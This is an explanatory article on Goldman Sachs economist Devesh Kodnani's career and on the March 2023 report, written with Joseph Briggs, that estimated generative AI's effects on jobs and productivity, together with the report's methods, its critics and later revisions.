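# Devesh Kodnani: Career and Work at Goldman Sachs

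## Who is Devesh Kodnani, and how did Kodnani come to write about AI?

Devesh Kodnani is an economist whose name appears on Goldman Sachs research reports from November 2022 onwards. Kodnani is best known for a March 2023 report, written with a more senior colleague, Joseph Briggs, on how generative AI might affect jobs and economic growth. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, as ChatGPT does. In the report, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that the technology could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Work is "exposed" when AI could do its tasks, which does not necessarily mean that anyone will lose a job. Economists use the term "displacement" when AI does most of the tasks in a worker's present job and the job is lost.

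Nearly all the public evidence about Kodnani's career comes from the Goldman reports. They give dates and show who worked with whom, but they include no biographies, and their bylines need careful reading.

### How Goldman's economists publish and sign their work

The reports come from the bank's Global Investment Research division, usually called Goldman Sachs Research, which writes about economies and markets for the bank's clients. Its global economics team forecasts growth, inflation and interest rates, and sometimes studies longer-run questions that could change those forecasts. The readers are mostly investors, who want a view on where the economy is heading before they buy or sell.

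*Top 10 Charts of 2022* (Hatzius, Struyven and colleagues, 2022), a year-end note, states in its disclosures that the research is for clients only, that all clients receive each report at the same time, and that analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including its investment banking revenue. Goldman also does business with a large share of the companies that the division covers. However, every analyst named on the cover certifies that the views are their own and that the firm's business interests have not influenced them. The conflict of interest is weaker for a forecast of national output than for a judgment about one company's shares, but it still exists. The public can read some reports, because Goldman posts shortened versions of its annual outlooks on its website and copies of other reports circulate online.

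A name can appear on a report's cover, in a tag after the title, or as a signature at the end. The cover lists everyone who certifies the views. The cover of the March 2023 report lists Jan Hatzius (the bank's chief economist), Briggs, Kodnani and Giovanni Pierdomenico. The tag is a pair of surnames in brackets, usually shorter than the cover list. *Revisiting Recession Facts* (2022), by Hatzius, Struyven and colleagues, has five names on its cover and the tag "(Milo/Struyven)". *Why a Recession Would Likely Be Mild* (2022), also by Hatzius, Struyven and colleagues, came out six weeks later with four names on its cover and the tag "(Hatzius/Struyven)".

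The tag probably names the people who wrote the piece, while the cover names the wider group responsible for it. The March 2023 report supports this, since its tag is "(Briggs/Kodnani)" and only Briggs and Kodnani signed under its last paragraph. Goldman does not explain the convention in its disclosures, so this is an inference. The order of the two names means little, since all three of these tags are alphabetical, and Daniel Milo, who comes first in the July 2022 tag, comes last on that report's cover.

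### The first bylines

The earliest known report with Kodnani's name is *Macro Outlook 2023*, which Hatzius, Struyven and Yulia Zhestkova published with Kodnani on 16 November 2022. Kodnani is listed last of the four on the cover, under Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC, the bank's US broker-dealer. Kodnani's name is not on the previous year's edition, *GS Macro Outlook 2022*, which Hatzius, Struyven, Zhestkova, Sid Bhushan and Daniel Milo published in November 2021. It is also not on the covers of the two recession reports from the summer of 2022. Kodnani's byline therefore seems to have first appeared between mid-August and mid-November of that year.

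That does not show when Kodnani joined the bank. Junior team members can work on reports for some time before being named on the cover, as Pierdomenico did. An acknowledgment at the end of the December 2022 charts note names him as a contributing analyst on the global economics team, but he is not on the cover. Three months later, he was one of the four people named on the cover of the AI report. Kodnani may have done similar uncredited work first, or may have come from another team or employer.

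*Macro Outlook 2023* is a good example of what the job involved. It appeared when central banks were quickly raising interest rates to bring down post-pandemic inflation, and most forecasters expected this to push the United States into recession. The team forecast world growth of 1.8% in 2023, in line with the consensus, but was more optimistic about the US, where it expected growth of 1.0% against a consensus of 0.4%. It put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 35%, compared with 65% for the median forecaster in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The team thought a mild recession had probably already begun in the euro area and the UK, where household energy bills had risen much more than in the US.

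The team's bolder claim was that US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, would fall from about 5% to about 3% by late 2023 while the unemployment rate rose by only half a percentage point (for example, from 3.5% to 4%). Earlier bouts of high inflation, especially in the 1970s, had ended with much larger job losses, so Hatzius and colleagues gave three arguments for why this time would be different.

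The most important argument was about where the excess demand for workers had gone. After the pandemic, employment as a share of the labor force had only returned to roughly its old level, but unfilled vacancies had shot up. An employer can withdraw a vacancy without dismissing anybody, so on this argument much of the cooling could happen through vacancies alone. The team tracked the excess demand with what it called the jobs-workers gap, total demand for labor minus total supply. It estimated that the gap had already shrunk from nearly 6 million to just over 4 million, and that it needed to reach about 2 million before wages would grow at a pace consistent with the inflation target.

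The other two arguments were about prices. Supply chains were recovering, and growth in asking rents on new leases had slowed sharply. The official price index also counts rents on existing leases, which adjust later, so the slowdown had not yet appeared in the published figures. Surveys and bond prices suggested that people still expected low inflation in the long run, unlike in the 1970s, when high inflation had become self-reinforcing.

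The team still expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its interest rate by another 1.25 points, to a peak of 5–5.25%, and not to cut it in 2023. Inflation-adjusted household incomes were recovering, which would push spending up again, and the team thought the Fed would need the higher rate to keep growth slow enough for the labor market to cool.

A year later, Hatzius, Wilson and Briggs, with Vickie Chang, Kodnani and Pierdomenico, wrote *Macro Outlook 2024*, dated 8 November 2023. They estimated that the US economy would grow by 2.4% in 2023 and the world economy by 2.7%. These were the bank's own estimates, made with more than seven weeks of the year left, not official statistics. By these estimates, the team had been right to disagree with the consensus, since the recession had not come, but its growth forecasts had been too low, by 1.4 percentage points for the US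 and 0.9 for the world.

The argument about vacancies held up better than the growth numbers. The 2024 outlook reported that job openings had fallen across the major economies with no rise in unemployment, whereas the team had expected a half-point rise in the US. But the team's confidence had wavered during 2023. It lowered its US recession probability to 25% in February, raised it back to 35% in March when several banks came under stress, and didn't lower it to 15% until September.

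It is impossible to say how much of this was Kodnani's work. The annual outlooks carry no author tag after the title, everyone on the cover certifies the same views, and forecasts for a dozen countries draw on more work than four or six people could do. Kodnani therefore deserves no particular credit for the recession call or blame for the growth numbers. The outlooks do show that Kodnani's early published work was ordinary macroeconomic forecasting, looking a year or two ahead, with results anyone could check.

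### From forecasts to AI

*Macro Outlook 2023* came out two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generative AI is not part of its argument. The charts note of 23 December 2022 doesn't cover the subject either. Its ten charts and three bonus exhibits deal with topics such as inflation, energy, housing, interest rates and China. By 26 March 2023, the team had published a report on AI that ran to sixteen pages plus an appendix and included material on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The team probably did most of the work in the first three months of 2023, although the idea may be older.

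The December note is the earliest known report with both Briggs and Kodnani on the cover. Kodnani's byline had already appeared, without Briggs's, on the global team's November outlook. This seems to be because Briggs had been working elsewhere in the same division. According to Aspen Ideas' *Joseph Briggs*, a speaker profile, he spent three years on Goldman's US economics team before co-leading the global one. Before that he was a senior economist at the Federal Reserve Board, where he briefed the governors and led work to build statistics on how wealth is distributed among households. He had also published in academic journals and taught at two universities.

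Briggs had written about the labor market while on the US team. The November 2021 outlook refers to his October report, *Will Worker Shortages Be Short-Lived?* AI's effect on jobs was a reasonable next subject for him. Kodnani has no comparable record of earlier publications, so it is much harder to say what Kodnani brought to the work.

It is unclear who proposed the AI report, or how Briggs and Kodnani divided the reading, data work and writing. Briggs was the more senior, so he may have set the question and Kodnani may have done much of the analysis, as is common on research teams, but this is a guess. The disclosures list everyone on the cover as an "analyst", including the chief economist, so they don't show rank or role. The tag and the signatures present the two as joint authors, which is the safest way to describe them.

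The outlooks used current data on prices, wages and vacancies to forecast the next year or so. The AI report's central result was an estimate of how much labor productivity, or output per hour worked, would rise over the ten years after businesses widely adopted AI, if the technology delivered on its promise. Nobody could check that estimate within a year. Hatzius and colleagues left the findings out of the bank's baseline forecasts, the central assumptions against which other scenarios are compared, because both the capability of AI and the speed of its adoption were too uncertain.

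That separation lasted only a few months. In November 2023, Hatzius and colleagues wrote in the 2024 outlook that the expected productivity gains from generative AI had recently led them to raise their longer-run growth forecasts, by 0.4 points a year for the US, 0.3 for other developed economies and 0.2 for the more advanced emerging ones. They also listed AI among the reasons interest rates might stay higher than before the pandemic, since companies would have to invest heavily to adopt it. Kodnani's name is on both documents. Kodnani kept working on the team's general forecasts, which now drew on the AI estimates.

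### Education and present position

What Kodnani studied, and where, is unclear, because no reliable public source on it has come to light.

Kodnani's present position is also uncertain. The latest known report by Briggs and Kodnani together dates from April 2024. The next annual outlook, *Macro Outlook 2025* (Hatzius, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), came out that November. Its cover names everyone from the previous year's cover except Kodnani (Hatzius, Dominic Wilson, Briggs, Chang and Pierdomenico), along with two new people, Sarah Dong and Megan Peters. Kodnani is also not on the covers of *The Positive Story of Global Aging* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), from May 2025, or *Global Economic Impacts of the War in Iran* (Briggs, Peters and Dong, 2026), from March 2026.

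The change between the two annual outlooks is the most informative of these. A short report on one subject may involve only two or three people, so a missing name there means little. But the annual outlook is a joint effort, and when everyone else from the previous year returns, one person's absence suggests that they had moved to other work by late 2024.

Absence from a report's cover does not show that Kodnani had left Goldman Sachs. Briggs was not on the cover of the global outlook in November 2021, although he was writing for the US team in the same division at the time. A cover can also omit contributors. The title tag of the 2025 report on aging includes an economist, Njie, who is not on its cover. Kodnani could have moved to another team, taken a job at the bank that involves no published research, or gone to a different employer. There is no known announcement of a move, and it is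 unclear whether Kodnani still works at Goldman Sachs.

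## What did the March 2023 report claim, and does its argument hold?

Briggs and Kodnani first estimated how much of today's work generative AI could do, and then how much faster labor productivity would grow once businesses had adopted it.

### How the authors counted exposed work

Hatzius and colleagues started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks of over 900 occupations. O\*NET sorts work into broad activities, such as getting information or scheduling, and rates how difficult each activity is in each occupation on a scale from 1 to 7. They reviewed earlier studies of possible uses of generative AI and judged 13 of 39 activities to be exposed. Nearly all of these involve handling information or organizing work, such as analyzing data, checking compliance with standards and doing routine administration.

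In the baseline, they then assumed that AI could do these activities at a difficulty level of 4 or below. For analyzing data, their examples are skimming a short article for its main point (level 2), working out the interest cost of financing a new building (level 4), and analyzing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals (level 6).

The authors measured each occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that were exposed, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor. To get a national figure, they weighted each occupation by the number of people it employs. They did the same for the euro area with European data and extended the results to the rest of the world by adjusting for each country's mix of industries. They assumed that AI would have no effect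 on farming in emerging economies.

By this method, about two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to some degree, and most of those have between a quarter and a half of their workload exposed. AI could do a quarter of current work tasks across the US economy. The share is 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but only 6% in construction. It is 24% in the euro area and 18% worldwide. The worldwide share is lower because emerging economies have fewer exposed jobs.

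Some of the detailed results look odd. The figure for farming, fishing and forestry is 28%, although the method excludes jobs done largely outdoors. The figure for computer and mathematical jobs is only one point higher, at 29%. The authors don't explain either figure. The computing figure may be low because none of the 13 chosen activities covers writing new software, which the report elsewhere lists as something generative AI can do.

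### What "300 million jobs" means

The 300 million figure comes from extending the estimates to the whole world. It counts full-time equivalents, which are amounts of work rather than individual jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the tasks of each of four clerks, the method counts one full-time equivalent as exposed, even if all four clerks stay employed.

Many readers took the number as a forecast of job losses. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, wrote in *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated". Silicon Republic wrote in *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* that they "could be lost". Goldman Sachs kept the word "expose" in its public summary and added that not all of the automated work would lead to layoffs.

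The authors estimated how many jobs AI might replace, but only for the US. They assumed that AI would probably replace a job if at least 50% of its weighted tasks were exposed, and would assist the worker if the share was between 10% and 49%. Below 10%, they assumed no effect. These cut-offs put 7% of US employment in the replaced group, 63% in the assisted group and 30% in the unaffected group. The 300 million figure is the global counterpart of the 25% of US work that is exposed, not of the 7% of US jobs that AI might replace.

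The report also doesn't explain how 18% of the world's work becomes 300 million jobs. Three hundred million is 18% of about 1.7 billion, which is around half of the world's workers. Workplace Insight's *Generative artificial intelligence set to boost GDP* described the figure as covering "big economies", so it may include only the countries that Goldman's economists follow.

### From exposed work to faster growth

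The estimate for US labor productivity adds up three effects. When AI takes over the work of displaced employees, companies produce the same output with fewer hours of labor. People who keep their jobs use some of the time AI saves them to produce more. Displaced workers then find new jobs and add to output again, although the authors assumed these jobs would be slightly less productive than the old ones.

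In the baseline, AI displaces about 7% of workers, most of whom find other work. Workers in partly exposed jobs become more productive at a rate in line with earlier studies of companies that adopted AI, which generally found gains of 2 to 3 percentage points a year. These effects occur over ten years, starting when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. Under these assumptions, AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth.

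That would double the recent pace, which was 1.5% by the report's figures. (Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* (2023) gave an average of 1.3% for the decade to 2022.) Compounded over ten years, the extra 1.5 percentage points a year would leave productivity about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16).

For all the countries Goldman covers, the report estimated a boost of 1.4 points a year. It concluded from this that widespread adoption could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. The report did not show how the 7% was derived from the 1.4 points, which would compound to about 15% over ten years in the countries covered.

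Briggs and Kodnani checked their AI estimate against the history of the electric motor and the personal computer. In both cases a productivity boom began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted it, and added about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. The AI estimate is similar, but the match is weak support because two very successful technologies are a poor guide to how a typical one turns out. The history also doesn't show when an AI boom would start, and the team left the AI estimate out of its baseline forecasts at the time. The report does not discuss AI safety or regulation.

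The authors tested the baseline by changing how difficult a task AI could do.

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed | Boost to annual US productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker AI (up to difficulty 2) | 14% | 0.3pp |
| Slightly weaker AI | 20% | 0.8pp |
| Baseline (up to difficulty 4) | 25% | 1.5pp |
| Slightly stronger AI | 26% | 2.4pp |
| Much stronger AI (up to difficulty 6) | 27% | 2.9pp |

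They also varied the speed of adoption and the number of workers displaced. The annual boost is about half the baseline if the gains take 20 years to arrive instead of ten, and about a third if they take 30. If AI displaces nobody, the boost falls only to about 1.2 points, while much greater displacement raises it to 2.4.

Between the table's baseline and its strongest case, the share of exposed work rises by only two points, but the productivity boost nearly doubles. The authors did not explain this difference. The small rise in exposure makes sense, because stronger AI can only do harder tasks within the same 13 activities. The jump in productivity may come from the 50% cut-off, since a small rise in exposure could push some large occupations past it, and the method would then treat everyone in them as displaced. The authors may also have assumed bigger gains for people who keep their jobs.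 They did not publish the formula, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Other writers soon treated the results as measurements. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google executives and researchers, cited the 25%, 46% and 44% figures as an example of "empirical research". The O\*NET data are empirical, but Kodnani and his co-authors used their own judgment to estimate what AI can do and did not test an AI system on any of the tasks.

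The limit at difficulty 4 is one such judgment. O\*NET's scale describes how demanding a task is for people, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The report's appendix puts testing an automobile transmission, which a chatbot cannot physically do, at level 2. Explaining a complex physics experiment to a general audience, which a chatbot can attempt, is at level 6.

Later tests suggest that no single cut-off separates the tasks AI can do from those it can't. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade AI output on more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text. Across 41 models, about 60% of the answers were good enough to use without edits. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that would take a person ten times as long. Length is not the same as O\*NET's difficulty rating, and the researchers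 had already screened out tasks unsuited to language models. Still, AI seems to fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones. Success was lowest in legal work, at just under 50%, although law is the second most exposed field in the Goldman estimates.

A separate problem is that Briggs and Kodnani weighted tasks by importance and complexity. Productivity is output per hour, so the relevant weight is how long each task takes. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used estimates of working time to build their own index of exposure. They compared it with a widely used 2023 index by Eloundou and colleagues. Most of the difference came from the choice of how much credit to give AI for tasks it could do only with additional software or access to a company's systems. They argued that no data can settle that choice.

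They did not examine the Goldman estimates, but Briggs and Kodnani faced the same choice and seem to have given full credit. One of their examples of automation is monitoring sensor readings for faults in factories and utilities, which ChatGPT could not do in 2023 unless somebody connected it to the sensors. Full credit is reasonable for an estimate of what AI might eventually do, but it makes the 25% a poor measure of what AI could do when the report came out.

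The 50% threshold for replacement has even less support. The authors introduced it "for illustration", yet a few pages later they listed the resulting 7% among the "key findings" that feed into the growth estimate. A job with 49% of its tasks exposed is not very different from one with 51%, and the outcome also depends on which tasks AI takes over, which the threshold doesn't account for. Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the researchers behind the 2026 worker tests, gave two examples on a Goldman Sachs podcast that June. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of taxi driving, so more people could do the job and pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, leaving fewer proofreaders, with better pay.

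The productivity estimate depends even more on the studies of companies than on the threshold. Most of the gain remains when AI displaces nobody, so most of it must come from people who keep their jobs. The authors based the size of that gain on five studies from 2019 to 2022, with results between 1.7 and 6.8 points a year. These studies looked at earlier kinds of AI, such as systems that classify images or make statistical predictions, and the authors acknowledged that this made it hard to extrapolate the results to generative AI. They did not mention that companies that adopt a technology early are often better managed, and might have grown faster without it. Extending the gain at a few early adopters to most of the economy, every year for ten years, is also a big step.

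The evidence that displaced workers will find new jobs is mixed, as the report's own charts show. One draws on work by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Another uses research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to show that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles. The report accepts that AI might therefore reduce demand for labor at first. In its baseline, most displaced workers still find jobs nearly as productive as their old ones, which fits the long-run record better than that of the last 40 years.

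The report's overview chart also wrongly describes generative AI as a pair of competing neural networks, one producing output and the other trying to tell it apart from human work. Some image generators work this way, but ChatGPT does not. Its underlying model learned to predict the next word in a text, and OpenAI then refined it using people's ratings of its answers. The mistake does not affect the report's figures, which depend on what AI can do, not how it learns. But the authors also had to judge which activities AI could take over, and the error is a reason not to rely too heavily on their technical judgment.

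### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a similar approach and got a far smaller estimate. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the economy-wide gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The paper was already circulating in 2024, and that June *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a Goldman report for clients, included an interview with Acemoglu and a reply by Briggs.

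Acemoglu began with the estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI. A study of computer vision found that automation would be worth the cost within ten years for only 23% of the tasks the technology could do. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Two studies of generative AI suggested that it saves 27% of labor costs on the tasks it affects. Labor is only part of the cost of production, so the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) comes to at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu reduced this to 0.53% because some tasks will be harder for AI to learn, and put the effect on GDP at 0.9%.

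Briggs converted the March 2023 baseline to the same measure and got 9.2%, about 17 times as much. The two sides started from similar shares of exposed work, 20% and 25%, so nearly all of the gap comes from their other assumptions. In Briggs's breakdown, about half of it comes from Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks will be worth automating within ten years. Briggs and Kodnani had in effect assumed 100%, once businesses had fully adopted the technology. About another quarter comes from Acemoglu leaving out the gains from workers moving into new jobs and taking on new tasks. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about cost savings.

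Briggs conceded that many exposed tasks were not worth automating in 2024 and might not be ten years later, and that the gains could come later than many people expected. But he argued that the cost of new technologies tends to fall quickly, and that fully automating the exposed tasks could save several thousand dollars per worker per year. He also thought it was wrong to leave out new tasks and occupations, given how much past growth had come from them. Acemoglu replied that new tasks are "not a law of nature" and depend on the kinds of AI that companies choose to build.

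Part of the disagreement is about dates. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024, whereas the ten years in the March 2023 report begin once half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Acemoglu thought the two sides differed more over timing than over what the technology could ultimately do. But timing does not explain the whole gap, because Briggs gave a Goldman estimate for Acemoglu's period that was still 6.1% of GDP, compared with Acemoglu's 0.9%.

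Neither side had good evidence on the most important figure, the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu's 23% comes from computer vision, where a company may have to pay for a system that does one narrow task. The costs of a general-purpose chatbot can be spread over many uses, so 23% is probably too low for much office work. The 100% in the Goldman baseline is a ceiling, since some exposed tasks will always be too rare or too awkward to automate. The 1.5-point estimate is therefore better read as what generative AI might add if nearly everything went well than as a forecast for any particular decade. On the June 2026 podcast, Briggs still used the same baseline, and Acemoglu still expected only limited job losses over the next five years.

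Only Briggs signed the 2024 reply. Kodnani, listed in the same issue as a "global economist" in Goldman's research division, is thanked there for two pages of charts on AI investment and adoption.

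## How did Briggs and Kodnani revise their estimates, and how have they held up?

Briggs and Kodnani wrote at least three more reports on AI together: one on investment in July 2023, one on long-run growth that October, and a review of progress in April 2024. They never withdrew their March 2023 estimate that widespread adoption would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The later reports covered how much companies would have to spend first and how much of the gain would arrive by a particular year.

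### Investment grew much faster than they forecast

Briggs and Kodnani expected spending on chips, data centers, software and new ways of working to come well before any large rise in productivity from AI. According to Goldman Sachs's public summary of the July report, they thought AI investment could approach $100 billion a year in the US and $200 billion worldwide by 2025. It might eventually peak at 2.5–4% of GDP in the US and 1.5–2.5% in other leading countries. By comparison, electricity and the personal computer had set off investment booms of up to 2% of US GDP.

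For the 2025 figure, the team used the revenue that Goldman's stock analysts expected AI suppliers to earn. They also used the number of companies that mentioned AI when presenting results to investors, because they had found that such mentions tend to come before a rise in capital spending. More than 16% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, had mentioned AI, up from under 1% in 2016.

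The forecast of $200 billion worldwide was much too low. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected the biggest cloud computing companies to invest $667 billion in 2026, 62% more than the year before, which puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Some of that was unrelated to AI. 卜, in *8000亿资本开支不是顶？*, a Chinese account of a later Goldman report, put the same companies' investment before the AI boom at more than $150 billion a year. Subtracting that from the 2025 total leaves up to $260 billion from just a handful of American companies.

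The analysts' revenue forecasts were probably the weak point. By spring 2024, analysts had raised their revenue forecasts for makers of AI hardware by about $250 billion, more than all the AI investment Briggs and Kodnani had expected worldwide in 2025. That July, the expected boost to AI suppliers' annual revenue reached $330 billion, according to Slashdot's *AI Investment Soars but Profitable Use Remains Elusive for Many Firms*.

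The long-run forecast looks better so far. In Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), Briggs estimated US investment in AI at $581 billion for 2026, or 1.8% of GDP. This estimate leaves out what the big cloud companies were already spending in 2022 and includes private companies and foreign ones that invest in the US. Briggs expected the share to reach 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, which would be within the range he and Kodnani gave in 2023.

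Whether it gets there is uncertain. The bank's newest forecast has global AI investment rising from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). But a few weeks earlier, Hatzius had told clients that AI's boost to growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027 and that worries about whether the boom could last had intensified (Lichtenberg, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026).

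Briggs and Kodnani also correctly expected AI investment to add little to GDP in the near term. They reasoned that such investment was a very small part of the economy, which later stopped being true. The contribution stayed small mainly because of imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when a US company buys Taiwanese chips for a data center, the investment and the imports largely cancel out. Hatzius explained in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* that much of the spending adds to Taiwanese and Korean GDP instead. In September 2026, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* still put the net contribution to US growth at only about 0.1 percentage points.

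The stock market seems to have mattered more. Goldman estimated that rising AI stock prices made households wealthier and so added 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the year to October 2026, or about 0.25% of GDP.

### Why 1.5 points became 0.4

In October 2023 Goldman Sachs included AI in its growth forecasts for the first time. According to the bank's summary, AI would start to have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and on other economies from 2028. The increases listed in the 2024 outlook are those the bank expected by 2034. For the US, it expected a boost of 0.1 points in 2027, rising to 0.4 points by 2034. Anstey (2023), writing for Bloomberg, gave the forecasts for the largest economies.

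| Economy | AI's boost to annual growth by 2034 | Growth forecast including AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.4pp | 2.3% |
| Euro area | 0.3pp | 1.4% |
| Japan | 0.3pp (by 2033) | 0.9% |
| China | 0.2pp | 3.2% |

The 1.5 figure from March and the 0.4 figure from October are not directly comparable, because the March estimate has no start date and the October forecast covers specific years. Briggs and Kodnani expected broad adoption in the US to pick up only in the second half of the 2020s. Cabral reports in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says* that they warned that "barriers to adoption may delay productivity growth" even if all the gains they thought possible eventually came.

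They also gave two reasons why AI would add less to GDP than its productivity gains suggested. The first was double counting. Goldman's forecasts already assumed continued technological progress, and investment in computing and communications had been the main source of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years. If a company buys AI instead of other software, some of the gain replaces growth that was already in the forecast.

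The second reason was that productivity growth might otherwise slow. The authors cited research suggesting that new technology adds a roughly fixed amount to productivity each year, not a fixed percentage. A yearly gain of 2 is 2% growth when productivity is 100, but only 1% when it is 200. On this view, growth keeps slowing until a major breakthrough raises the yearly amount, and part of AI's contribution only offsets the slowdown.

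In Nathan and Grimberg's June 2024 report, Briggs wrote that the October forecast was equivalent to 6.1% more US GDP by 2034, before subtracting the offsets for double counting and the underlying slowdown. By a rough calculation, that is about 0.7 points a year over the eight years from 2027, so slow adoption roughly halves the 1.5 points. If the published boost rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 points over the same years, it adds only about 2% to GDP, which means the two offsets remove about two-thirds of the 6.1%.

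The second offset depends on AI not being a breakthrough on the scale of the first two industrial revolutions. The team had found only three such breaks since the 1500s, and Briggs and Kodnani called the more extreme predictions "very premature", given the limits of AI models at the time. They expected AI to handle easier, time-consuming tasks for the foreseeable future. Models have become far more capable since then, so this part of the forecast is the most likely to prove too cautious.

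### From 7% to 15% of world GDP

Briggs and Kodnani raised their estimate of AI's eventual effect on the world economy while making cautious forecasts for particular years. In their March report, they put the effect at 7% of global GDP. By July, Goldman was calling 7% the direct effect and saying the total could be closer to 13%. Kamel, in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade*, quoted the two conditions for the higher figure, that very few workers permanently lose their place in the workforce and that the capital stock grows in line with labor productivity. In October, the two economists assumed both conditions in their baseline and gave a range of 10–15%.

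The capital stock is the equipment, buildings and software that people work with. More productive workers need more of it to produce as much as they could. On Briggs's 2024 figures for the US, a 15% rise in labor productivity would raise output by about 9% with the existing capital, since labor accounts for 62% of output, and by the full 15% once capital had caught up.

Most of the increase from 7% to 15% seems to come from more favorable assumptions about workers and capital rather than a higher estimate of what AI can do. None of these figures is tied to a date, so they cannot yet be checked against data.

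The forecast for 2027 will also be hard to check, because US statisticians often revise their estimates of annual growth by more than the 0.1 percentage point boost it predicts. A useful test will have to wait until the early 2030s, when the predicted boosts are larger, and even then it will require an estimate of what growth would have been without AI.

### The April 2024 review

In *The AI Transition One Year Later*, published in April 2024, Briggs and Kodnani concluded that the transition was on track but that large economic effects were still several years away. Only about 5% of US companies were using generative AI in regular production. Investment was moving much faster, with semiconductor makers' revenues up about 50% since early 2023.

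In an interview for Goldman Sachs's website, Briggs explained the gap between investment in AI and its use. Companies first had to train capable models and then build enough computing and electrical capacity to run them for everyday work. Executives who saw the potential still worried about privacy, their own lack of knowledge, and spending too much on an early version of the technology. Briggs did not change the growth forecast, because it assumed no boost from AI before 2027.

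Kodnani's charts from the review show that AI investment and use were still at an early stage. Shipments of some AI-related components from US factories had surged, but the national accounts showed no extra investment in AI hardware or software. AI use was highest in computing, web search, and film and sound recording, and lowest in construction.

Briggs also said that studies of AI in a few specific uses had found an average productivity gain of about 25%. He took this as support for the forecast, but it is weak evidence because a worker who does one task 25% faster may spend only a small part of the week on it.

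### Adoption and productivity since then

AI adoption has risen a good deal, although it is hard to say by how much. In August 2025 Goldman cited a survey in which 9.3% of US companies had used generative AI in production during the previous two weeks. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and at about 37% for companies with at least 250 employees.

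Some of the apparent doubling comes from a change in how the Census Bureau runs its survey. The change took place in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Under the old method, the adoption rate had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, so there was also a large real increase.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that around 70% of the executives' firms were actively using AI. Briggs and Kodnani expected the productivity boom to begin at about 50% adoption, a level the economy has already passed according to the executives' answers but is less than halfway to according to the Census figures.

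The Census figures probably give a better idea of how much AI has changed the way companies work. A firm can count as an adopter long before it reorganizes its work. Even in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no impact from AI over the previous three years.

The productivity data show no clear effect either. Lichtenberg reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026 that AI had not lifted the San Francisco Fed's measure of productivity. Slok also found that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500.

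This is equally consistent with the forecast of no measurable effect before 2027 and with Acemoglu's much lower estimate, so it cannot show which side is right. Goldman's economists still expected the investment to raise productivity.

Work by Elsie Peng, another Goldman economist, suggests that the payoff could take longer than Briggs and Kodnani thought. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, Peng compared US industries after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. Investment in computing and communications slightly reduced productivity for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in the twelfth, at about 0.6 points a year. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 is the equivalent starting point, the gains from AI would show up in about 2030 and peak around 2034.

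Peng puts the peak in the year the October 2023 forecasts end, but the start three years later than in those forecasts. The size of Peng's estimate is also a problem for the March 2023 report, which used the 1.5-point productivity boom of the computer age to check its AI estimate. Peng's figure covers only the effect of investment in the technology, while the 1.5 points cover the whole boom, so the two are not directly comparable. But if computers caused only part of that boom, it is a less useful guide to what AI alone can do.

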